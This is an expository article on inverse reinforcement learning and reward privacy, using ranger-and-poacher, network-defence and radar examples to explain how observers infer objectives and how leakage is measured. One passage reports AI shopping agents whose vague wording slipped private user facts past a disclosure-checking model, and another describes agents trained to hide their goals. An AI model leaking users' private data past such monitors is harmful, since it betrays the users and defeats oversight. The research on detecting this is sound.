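# Inverse reinforcement learning and reward privacy: how observers infer an agent's objective from its actions

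## Agents, hidden rewards and the observer's problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its actions. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. An observer assumes that the agent's actions serve some objective and looks for one that would explain them. Arora and Doshi (2018), who surveyed the field, describe IRL as a way to model another agent's preferences without specifying them by hand.

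Much of this work is benign. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions economists who want to know what workers value in a job, health researchers who study how doctors weigh risk against benefit, and engineers who want a machine to fly a helicopter the way an expert pilot does. But the methods work just as well for an observer from whom the agent wants to hide its objective. A poacher who studies a ranger's rounds to learn where the animals are is doing a kind of IRL. Reward privacy is the degree to which such an observer does not know a specified fact about the agent's objective.

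### Decision processes

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) uses one to describe the defence of a computer network. Each machine is in one of four *states*: normal, targeted (under attack but intact), exploited (an attacker has used one of its weaknesses) or breached (the attacker has full control). At each step the machine's controller picks one of three *actions*: wait, defend or reset. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of moving from each state to the next under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

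The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action. In this example, a machine earns 10 per step, minus 0.1 if it is targeted, 3 if it is exploited or 4 if it is breached, and minus another 5 if it defends. A reset replaces these penalties with a flat 20 in any state. Waiting therefore earns 10 in the normal state and 6 in the breached state, defending a breached machine earns 1, and a reset always earns −10.

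On these numbers waiting has the highest immediate reward in every state. Only the future can make a reset worthwhile, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts: the agent multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ to the power t. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy, and the *Q-value* is the same total for an agent that first takes some particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

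$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right],$$

where s′ is the state that follows.

In the original problem, the machines change state partly at random. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that a normal machine stays normal, a breach lasts until someone resets the machine, and a reset always works. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 0.9. A normal machine that waits forever then has the value 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. A breached machine that resets now gets −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80. If it waits one step and then resets, it gets 6 + 0.9 × 80 = 78, and if it never resets, it gets 60. The best policy is therefore to reset a breached machine at once, even though resetting has the worst immediate reward. If the discount factor were below 0.8, the best policy under the same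 reward function would be to leave the machine breached.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. For the breached machine that resets at once, the pair "breached, reset" has occupancy 1, and the pair "normal, wait" has 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 9. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × (−10) + 9 × 10 = 80, the same value as before. The same calculation gives the value of any policy. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) scale the measure by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to one, which makes no substantive difference. If the agent visits every state, the occupancy measure and the policy determine each other, so an observer who has counted the visits can work out the policy.

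### Two decision rules

To predict what an agent will do, we need both its reward function and its *decision rule*, the way its actions depend on its reward. A much smaller example shows the difference between the two usual rules. Each day, a ranger can visit one of three sites. Visits to sites A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, which might be the number of animals each visit protects. There is only one state, because the ranger faces the same choice every morning whatever happened the day before. The ranger knows the three values, but a poacher does not.

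Under the *optimal* rule, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value, so this ranger goes to A every day. If two sites tied for the highest Q-value, the ranger could go to either, or choose randomly between them with any probabilities.

A *soft-optimal* agent takes better actions exponentially more often, but it takes the others too:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}.$$

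τ is the *temperature*. As it approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, and as it grows, the probabilities of the actions approach equality. The ranger's choice of site doesn't affect future rewards, so they cancel out of the formula, leaving only the immediate rewards of 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the three sites get weights e³ ≈ 20.1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, which total about 28.5.

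| Ranger's decision rule | Days at A | Days at B | Days at C | Average reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 2.87 |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 2.64 |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 5 | 42.2% | 34.6% | 23.2% | 1.96 |

The exponential form may look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple change to the objective. Give the agent a bonus for unpredictability, equal to τ times the *entropy* of its choice, −Σ π log π. Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. Kang works through the case τ = 1. In each state the agent looks for probabilities q that maximise Σ qQ + H(q), where H is the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q − log q − 1 − η = 0 for each action, where η is a constant that makes the probabilities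 sum to one, and so q is proportional to exp(Q). The maximum itself is log Σ exp(Q). That expression takes the place of the best Q-value when the agent looks ahead, so for a general temperature the Q-values in the formula above satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tau\log\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q(s',a')/\tau\right)\right].$$

The ranger example illustrates this. Going to A every day gives a reward of 3 and no entropy, for a total of 3. Choosing among the sites with equal odds gives an expected reward of 1.67 and an entropy of 1.10, for a total of 2.77. The soft-optimal mixture at temperature 1 gives 2.64 plus 0.71, or 3.35, the highest total of any mixture.

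The same formula can also be read without assuming that the agent likes randomness. Econometricians who study "dynamic discrete choice" assume that the agent always takes the option that looks best at the time, but that a private random shock changes each option's worth in each period. Fresh tracks might raise the worth of B one morning, and a washed-out road might lower the worth of A the next. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, with a spread that matches the temperature, the choices have exactly the soft-optimal frequencies. Kang proves that the two models coincide, so an observer cannot tell which is right from any amount of data on states and actions.

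### The inverse problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the computer looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer has the states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and an optimal policy, and looks for the reward function that best supports that policy (*How You Act Tells a Lot*, 2019).

In practice, the observer rarely has the agent's policy. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the usual kind of data, a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The trajectories never include the rewards. For our poacher, a trajectory is a list of site visits, such as A, A, B, A.

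Observers also differ in which rewards they consider possible at the start. IRL normally starts from the set of all reward functions, which for the ranger means any three numbers. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) instead studies an observer who has a short list of candidate rewards, one of them true, and sees a single run of behaviour. A poacher who already knows that the herd is at either A or B has this kind of problem, with far fewer possibilities to distinguish.

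In economics, the question of what actions reveal about an agent's objective goes back to Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1938 that a theory of consumers could start from what they buy. Ten years later, Samuelson wrote that the individual "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", if there is a consistent pattern to reveal. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more has revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom adds that the same shopper should not reveal the opposite preference on another day. Isaac notes in lecture notes on the subject that Samuelson's aim was to rid consumer theory of the concept of utility altogether, not to recover anyone's hidden utility function. Later economists turned the idea into tests of whether any utility function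 fits a record of purchases.

Control engineers started with controllers and asked which objectives they optimized. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took an optimal policy and its constraints as given, asked which criteria would lead to it, and solved some simple cases. A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices that make a given control law optimal. Kalman answered this completely for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. A stable control law is optimal for some such loss exactly when its "return difference", a classical measure of the effect of feedback, has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency, so a control law can be stable without being optimal for any loss in that class.

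Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Like Kalman, Ng and Russell had to describe a set rather than a single function. They gave two algorithms for an observer who knows the whole policy and a third for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite number of trajectories.

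### Who wants a reward kept secret

Patrols are the clearest case. Chirra and colleagues describe forest rangers who have to monitor several animal populations while poachers watch where they go. Their second example is an urban police force that assigns each district a reward based on crime rates, wealth and similar factors, and would prefer that its patrols not reveal the ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) takes the perspective of an intruder who wants to get past a patrolling robot undetected. The intruder has to learn how the robot behaves while staying out of sight, and most of the time can only hear it move.

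In Kim and colleagues' network problem, the secret is which machines matter. Five machines run side by side. One or two are real, and the others are decoys with rewards 1% as large. The attacker watches all five, estimates a reward function from their behaviour, and targets the machine that seems most important. Defenders can also be the observers. The study of cyber adversaries mentioned above uses IRL to infer attackers' preferences.

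Radar engineers face the same problem. A "cognitive" radar adapts its waveform and beam to the target, maximising a utility function under a limit on resources. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry are concerned that an adversary who can estimate the utility function could work out the radar's strategy and design interference to defeat it. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) describes how the adversary could make that estimate by sending a drone to probe the radar, recording each response, and looking for a utility function that predicts the next one.

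The private information in a reward function sometimes belongs to a third party, who may never have heard of reward functions. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, point out that designers often build reward functions from people's data. A shopping site's recommender, for example, tracks what a customer buys and how long the customer hovers over items without buying them. Prakash and colleagues see the same privacy risk in trading, autonomous driving and home robots.

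In many of these cases the agent cannot hide its actions. Kim and colleagues make this point about anything that moves in public, such as a self-driving car, whose owner cannot stop a neighbour from noticing when it leaves and returns.

### The argument that the reward will leak

The ranger can lock the three numbers in a safe, but observers can still see the ranger walk to the sites. The argument that the safe fails to keep the numbers private rests on four premises.

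- **(a) The rewards that fit the behaviour agree on what the observer wants to know.** Say the poacher wants to know which site is worth most. If every set of three numbers that would explain the patrols puts A on top, it makes no difference which set is the true one. A poacher who wants to know whether B is worth a trip at all needs agreement on that instead.
- **(b) The observer knows the decision rule.** The poacher knows whether the ranger always goes to the best site or is soft-optimal, and in the second case at what temperature.
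- **(c) The observer knows the dynamics and sees enough.** The ranger's dynamics are trivial. With the network, the observer has to know how likely a reset is to work, and has to have watched the machines in the states that matter. Prakash and colleagues grant their attacker complete knowledge of both the environment and the policy.
- **(d) The agent does not alter its behaviour to hide its reward.** The ranger walks the same rounds that the ranger would walk if nobody were looking. Chirra and colleagues observe that IRL methods ordinarily take this for granted.

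Given (b) and (c), the observer can predict the behaviour that any reward function would produce, and can rule out every reward function that does not match what the agent did. The true reward function remains, by (d), because the agent's behaviour came from that reward through that decision rule. Many other reward functions may remain too, but by (a) they all imply the same answer to the observer's question. The observer can therefore reach the correct answer without identifying the true reward function.

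## What it means for a reward to be private

A poacher who watches a ranger's patrols can learn that site A is better than site B without learning how many animals A protects. A reward function can therefore be private in one respect and not in another, and different facts about it require different measures of privacy.

### Four things an observer may want to know

The *exact reward values* are the most that an observer can learn. For the ranger they are 3, 2 and 0.

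The *policy order* is the ranking of all policies from best to worst. It contains more information than the ranking of the three sites, because the ranger can also choose at random. Under the rewards (3, 2, 0), going to B every day earns 2, and tossing a coin between A and C earns 1.5 on average. Under (3, 1, 0), the sites rank the same way, but the coin toss beats B. An observer who knows the whole policy order for (3, 2, 0) can therefore work out that the gap between B and C is two thirds of the gap between A and C. The observer can't work out the rewards themselves, because (30, 20, 0) and (103, 102, 100) give the same policy order. For one-off choices like the ranger's, two reward functions give the same order exactly when one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this standard result as an analogy for longer problems.

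The *set of optimal policies* contains only the highest-ranked policies. For the ranger, the only such policy is "always go to A", so the set doesn't determine how B and C rank against each other.

An observer with a short list of *candidate rewards* wants to know which one is true.

The exact values determine the policy order, and the policy order determines the set of optimal policies, but neither step works in reverse. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general test, by which one fact determines another if any two reward functions that agree on the first also agree on the second. By this test, the policy of a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature falls between the exact values and the policy order. At temperature 1, a ranger with rewards (3, 2, 0) goes to A on 70.5% of days,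 while one with rewards (30, 20, 0) would go there on more than 99.99%, so the policy reveals the scale of the rewards, which the policy order does not. But rewards of (103, 102, 100) would produce the same patrols as (3, 2, 0), so the policy does not reveal the exact values.

What the poacher must learn to identify the true reward depends on the list of candidates. Knowing the best site is enough to choose between (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0). Choosing between (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) requires the policy order, and even that is not enough to choose between (3, 2, 0) and (30, 20, 0). Identifying the true candidate, though, also gives the poacher its exact values.

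### What each fact is good for

To *predict* an optimal ranger, the poacher needs only the set of optimal policies, as long as nothing changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes what can go wrong when something does change. A learner that believes A > C > B, when the truth is A > B > C, behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then goes to C, the worst place. Similarly, if a flood closes A, a poacher who knows only that A is best would need the policy order to predict that the ranger will go to B.

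Knowing the policy order is also not enough after some other changes to the environment. Suppose a machine's reset works half the time, and the reward depends on whether it works. A reward of −10 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 0 for success and −20 for failure, so the two produce the same policy order. If an upgrade makes the reset work 90% of the time, the averages become −10 and −2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, an observer who knows only the Q-values under the old dynamics cannot rule out any expected reward under the new ones.

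An observer can sometimes intercept an agent just by knowing which of two candidate goals it has. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained two agents, Alice and Bob, to race to one of two doors. Only Alice knew the right door, but Bob started closer to both. Each agent needed a key that fitted the door, so Alice's choice of key showed Bob the right door, and he won or tied in about 100% of games. When the researchers penalised Alice for informative actions, she often took a longer route to a master key that opened both doors, and Bob won or tied in much less than half of the games.

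Chirra and colleagues also warn that an observer could use a recovered reward to *manipulate* the agent into doing things it should not. To do this, the observer needs to know how the agent trades one thing off against another. Suppose the poacher wants to lure the ranger from A to B with false tracks. If the poacher knows the exact values, he knows that the tracks have to suggest more than one extra animal at B. If he knows only the policy order, he can work out that B's lead over C has to grow by more than half, but not how many animals that is. The set of optimal policies alone doesn't let him work out either the number or the proportion.

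### Comparing the recovered reward with the true one

Suppose the poacher has run an IRL method on the patrols and recovered three numbers. The obvious way to measure how much has leaked is to compute how far these numbers are from the true ones. The *L1 distance* is the sum of the absolute differences, the *L2 distance* is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the *L-infinity distance* is the largest absolute difference. Prakash and colleagues use all three, after dividing each reward function by its own norm so that scale doesn't affect the result. They also count the entries that change sign, and they treat a larger distance as more privacy.

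The table compares the true rewards (3, 2, 0) with four recovered rewards. The last three measures are explained below.

| Recovered reward | Raw L2 | L2 after rescaling | Correlation | EPIC distance | True return of its best policy | What the poacher has right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 20, 0) | 32.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 3 | The whole policy order |
| (103, 102, 100) | 173.2 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | 3 | The whole policy order |
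| (2.4, 2.6, 0) | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 2 | Only that C is worst |
| (3, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 3 | Only that A is best |

Ranking the four reward functions by raw distance from the truth gets their usefulness to the poacher almost exactly backwards. (30, 20, 0) is far from the truth but reveals everything except the scale, while (2.4, 2.6, 0) is the closest of the four but leads the poacher to the wrong site. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and give the same preferences, or arbitrarily close and give opposite ones. Multiplying a reward function by a huge positive number changes no preference, and a tiny reward function is close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

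Rescaling fixes the first row but not the second, where the only change was to add 100 to every site. The sign count is no better, because it assigns no privacy to (2.4, 2.6, 0), which has no sign changes.

Chirra and colleagues point out that defences that hide the true reward among its close neighbours, as differential privacy does, may fail to hide the important fact, because the neighbours may share it. For example, every reward function within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 of (3, 2, 0) has A as the best site, so a poacher who cannot tell them apart still knows where to go.

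### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

Correlation is unaffected by rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it, which is all the ranger's one-state problem requires. With several states, the reward can also be changed by *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. This preserves the order of policies but can change the correlation.

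Suppose the ranger spends each night at one of two camps, North or South, and earns 1 for each night at South, with a discount factor of 0.9. Shaping this reward with a potential of 0 at North and −1 at South gives the second column below. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but the correlation between the two rewards is only 0.10.

| Move | Reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either |
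|---|---|---|---|
| North to North | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| North to South | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| South to North | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| South to South | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to deal with this. It first converts each reward function to a canonical form. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, with the action and the next state drawn at random, without regard to the dynamics, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical reward for a move is then

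$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,m(s')-\gamma M.$$ For the shaped move from South to North this gives 1 − 1.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.55 = −0.5. The unshaped reward gives 0 − 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.5 as well. The potential of a state affects the reward for a move and the averages in opposite directions, so it cancels.

The second step removes scale by converting the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In the ranger's one-state problem, the canonical form is the reward minus its average, so the EPIC distances in the first table follow directly from the correlations.

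EPIC is a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different things. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes it suitable for comparing reward functions, because functions that assign different rewards can lead to identical behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimizing a recovered reward instead of the true one. If D is the distance between the true reward R and the recovered reward, the best policy for the recovered reward earns at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ) less true return than the best policy for R. K is larger when the moves used to compute D cover the two policies' moves less well. A small D therefore guarantees that some information about the reward has leaked, but a large D does not guarantee privacy, because it only loosens the bound.

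The measured distance between two rewards can depend heavily on which moves are used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a false prize in a place that agents rarely visit. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves from random exploration, but 0.397 on moves from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

### STARC, and how errors can pass for privacy

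For a privacy claim, the more worrying error is a large distance between two reward functions that agree on everything the observer cares about. EPIC can produce this error because it ignores the dynamics. Suppose a river now stops the ranger from going from South to North, and the reward for that impossible move changes from 0 to 5. No policy's return changes, but the EPIC distance between the old and new rewards, with all four moves weighted equally, is about 0.60. A defender might count this distance as privacy even though the observer knows the whole policy order. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had already proposed DARD, which takes the dynamics into account, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that impossible moves can affect DARD too.

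Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proposed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, which first convert each reward function to a canonical form. This removes every difference that leaves the order of policies intact, except scale. Such differences include changes to the reward for impossible transitions, and changes that shift reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same. The metrics then divide by a norm to remove scale and measure the distance between the results. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the policy orders match. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of return, so a large distance guarantees that the recovered reward ranks some policy above another that is much better under the true reward. Any other pseudometric with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors. In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of reward functions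 in random environments, STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the return lost, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

In large environments, though, STARC distances have to be estimated from samples, and sampling noise inflates the estimates. In Reacher, a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the correct distance is zero. The estimate for the negative of the true reward was 1.71. The ranking is still useful, but a defender who saw only the 0.90 could easily conclude that the reward was protected.

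The largest possible distance does not give the best possible privacy either. The recovered reward (−3, −2, 0) has an EPIC distance of 1, the maximum, from the ranger's. But if a method reliably produced the exact reverse of the true reward, the observer could recover the truth by reversing the sign.

The natural measure for the set of optimal policies is the true return of the policy that is best under the recovered reward. Chirra and colleagues use it alongside correlation and EPIC. If the poacher recovers (2.4, 2.6, 0), the best policy under that model sends the ranger to B, so the true return is 2. This falls short of the maximum of 3 by a third of the range between the best and worst policies. If the poacher recovers (3, 0, 2), the true return is 3. That score is right if the poacher wants only the best site, but misleading if the poacher also cares about B and C. Gleave and colleagues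 note that the measure can also understate the quality of a recovered reward, because a training algorithm may fail to find a good policy even when the reward is correct.

### Measures that cover every observer

All of these distances depend on one reward recovered by one IRL method. A better method might recover more from the same patrols. To rule that out, we have to measure how much information about the reward the behaviour itself contains.

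Suppose the poacher considers (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) equally likely, and knows that the ranger is soft-optimal at temperature 1. A visit to A is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the first candidate, a visit to B is 2.7 times as likely under the second, and a visit to C is equally likely under both. After the record A, A, B, A, the odds are e² ≈ 7.4 to 1 for the first candidate, which is the true one. Its *posterior probability* has risen from 50% to 88%.

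That number depends on which days the poacher happened to watch. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives its average for the best possible observer. With two equally likely candidates, this observer is right with probability ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two candidates in the probability of any event the observer could see. The poacher is right 72% of the time after one day of patrols and 90% after a week. The paper also proves an upper bound on TV that grows with the square root of the number of independent sessions, so an agent that reveals little in one session can still reveal a lot over many.

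The TV limit applies however the observer processes the observations, but only if the calculation includes everything the observer sees. He and colleagues tested shopping agents that knew private facts about their users. One model checked what the agents told a store's assistant for disclosures. In the sessions where it found none, another model could still guess better than chance which of two sets of private facts the agent had. Its advantage was 0.23 or 0.29, depending on the agent's instructions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is certainty. The agents had replaced the facts with vaguer phrases that still revealed them.

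*Mutual information* measures how much the behaviour reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward. For an agent with a goal G, state S and action A, Strouse and colleagues use the mutual information between goal and action in a given state, which is a difference between two entropies:

$$I(A;G\mid S)=H(A\mid S)-H(A\mid S,G).$$

The first term is how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows only the state, and the second is how unpredictable it is to someone who also knows the goal. The poacher starts with one bit of uncertainty about the goal, and a single patrol removes about 0.15 bits. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) measures the uncertainty that remains, the conditional entropy of the secret, which here is about 0.85 bits after one patrol. The observer in that paper knows both the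 policy and the dynamics.

If the mutual information between everything the observer sees and the secret is zero, no observer can guess the secret better than chance. If it is above zero, it is an upper limit on what an observer can learn, and one with little computing power may learn less. Because mutual information is an average, it can be low even if the observer occasionally learns the whole secret. For example, a ranger who goes to C on 99 days out of 100 and to the best site on the other leaks only 0.01 bits per day, but the poacher learns which site is best on that one day.

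These measures can support a claim of privacy. Raw and rescaled norms cannot, because they can be large even when everything has leaked. A small EPIC or STARC distance, or a high true return, is good evidence of a leak, but a large STARC distance or a low return shows only that one attack failed. The stronger measures require someone to specify the candidate reward functions and how likely each one is, which is far harder when the observer starts from all possible reward functions.

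### Other secrets that behaviour can reveal

Keeping a reward private is different from keeping the data behind it private. The ranger's three numbers might summarise thousands of animal sightings. A poacher can learn the numbers without learning about any one sighting, and a method that protects each sighting may still reveal the numbers.

Keeping a policy private is also different from keeping a reward private. A poacher who has counted the ranger's visits can predict tomorrow's patrol from the counts alone, without a reward function. Gleave and colleagues tested a method that learns a reward function and a policy together from a simulated expert in a maze. It copied the expert's behaviour but largely missed the objective. The learned policy scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent trained on the learned reward scored −27.3.

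Behaviour can also reveal the agent's surroundings. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) considers an observer who sees only the actions and wants to infer part of the hidden state. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Xinlei Pan and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to infer the environment's dynamics. The attacker knows the reward function, the possible states and actions, and where the agent starts, and can query the trained policy for its action in any situation. This is in effect IRL with the roles of the reward and the dynamics swapped.

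An agent that had learned to cross a grid with obstacles prompted this research. When the researchers removed the obstacles, the agent still took the same detours. It had memorised the map, so its policy contained information about the map.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot navigated 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells, sensing the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker knew a few general rules, such as that walls are one cell thick and that all the free space is connected. The attacker generated random floor plans that obeyed these rules, trained a policy for each, and scored how often that policy agreed with the robot's. The attacker then kept the best plans, combined and mutated them to make new ones, and repeated the process. This method got 89.55% of the cells right for robots that always took the action their policy rated highest, and 95.83% for robots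 that chose at random according to learned probabilities. Random search got 61.31% and 68.55%. The randomised robots leaked more because the attacker could compare whole sets of probabilities instead of single actions.

Pan and colleagues also tried to identify a policy's training environment from a list of candidates. They trained many policies in each of five to nine versions of an environment, such as roads with different amounts of friction, and recorded how well each policy did in every version. A classifier trained on these scores then guessed which version a new policy had been trained in. It was right 81.3% of the time for a hopping robot with six candidates (chance is 17%) and 94.3% of the time for a racing car with five (chance is 20%). They expect policies that work well in many environments to leak less, because a robot that can plan a route through any building, for example,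 doesn't have to memorise the one it trained in.

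## How an observer computes a reward from behaviour

A poacher can't test every possible reward function against the ranger's patrols, because there are infinitely many sets of three numbers. IRL methods instead calculate a reward from the patrols. They differ in the data they need and in how they choose among the rewards that fit.

### Linear inequalities

Ng and Russell's first algorithm, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, takes as input the complete policy of an optimal agent, the dynamics and the discount factor. For a fixed policy, every value is a linear function of the rewards, so each choice of one action over another gives the observer a linear inequality in the rewards.

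Take the controller that resets a breached machine at once. Suppose an attacker knows that waiting in the normal state earns 10 and that a reset earns −10, but not what waiting in the breached state earns. Call that unknown reward w. Resetting now is worth 80, and waiting one step before resetting is worth w + 0.9 × 80. Since the controller resets, w can be at most 8. (The true figure is 6.)

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the general form for costs that depend only on the state. For rewards, it becomes

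$$(P^{*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P^{*})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

where P* holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a holds those under action a. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the list of state values. The inequality therefore requires the agent's chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to.

For a ranger who goes to A every day, the inequalities reduce to A being worth at least as much as B and at least as much as C. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies both. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell maximise the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one. They also cap the size of each reward and subtract from this gap a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. A standard linear-programming solver can then find the answer.

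With a cap of 3, the program's answer for the ranger is (3, −3, −3) if λ is below 0.5, (3, 0, 0) if it is between 0.5 and 1, and (0, 0, 0) if it is higher. The true values are (3, 2, 0). The program identifies the best site when λ is below 1, but it cannot separate B from C because this ranger never visits either. The choice between the first two answers depends entirely on λ, which the poacher picks.

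The third algorithm is for an observer who has only trajectories. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the algorithm represents the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of a state. The observer looks for weights under which the recorded behaviour earns more reward than the policies on a list. The observer then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats the search.

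### Afriat's test

Economists have a related test for an agent that repeatedly spends a budget at changing prices. The test doesn't require dynamics, a discount factor or a list of features. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem gives the exact condition under which some utility function explains all the purchases, assuming that more of any good is always better.

Suppose the ranger has 12 litres of fuel a day to divide between the north and south of the park. On Monday an hour in the north takes 1 litre and an hour in the south takes 2, and on Tuesday these amounts are reversed. The ranger spends 2 hours in the north and 5 in the south on Monday, then 5 in the north and 2 in the south on Tuesday. Each day's plan would have used only 9 litres on the other day, so the ranger has revealed a preference for each plan over the other. That breaks Samuelson's weak axiom, and no utility function fits both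 days.

Now suppose the ranger instead spends 8 hours in the north and 2 in the south on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. Each plan would have cost 18 litres on the other day, so there is no contradiction. In general, let α_k be the prices and β_k the purchases on occasion k. A utility function exists exactly when there are numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that

$$\phi_s-\phi_k-\lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_k)\le 0\quad\text{for all }k,s.$$

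φ_k stands for the utility of purchase k, and λ_k for the extra utility that one more unit of budget would have bought. Krishnamurthy notes that checking N purchases takes a linear program with about N² constraints and 2N unknowns. The solution also supplies a utility function, the smallest of N linear functions:

$$\hat U(\beta)=\min_k\{\phi_k+\lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta-\beta_k)\}.$$

For the consistent ranger, we can set both φs to 0 and both λs to 1. With x hours in the north and y in the south, the utility is the smaller of x + 2y − 12 and 2x + y − 12. If both regions cost 1 litre an hour on Wednesday, this function predicts 6 hours in each. Other utility functions that pass the test predict very different splits, so two days of data are little help in predicting the third. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends keeping the whole set of utility functions that fit instead of picking one.

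When the agent is a radar, the drone's manoeuvres correspond to the prices and the radar's responses to the purchases. The observer can choose the manoeuvres, whereas the IRL observers elsewhere in this section only watch. Afriat's test also checks whether the agent is maximising anything, which is an assumption built into Ng and Russell's program.

### Matching feature counts

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses IRL to copy an expert's performance. The method takes trajectories, the dynamics and a list of features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. If a learner's feature expectations match the expert's, the learner has the same expected return as the expert, whatever the true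 weights are.

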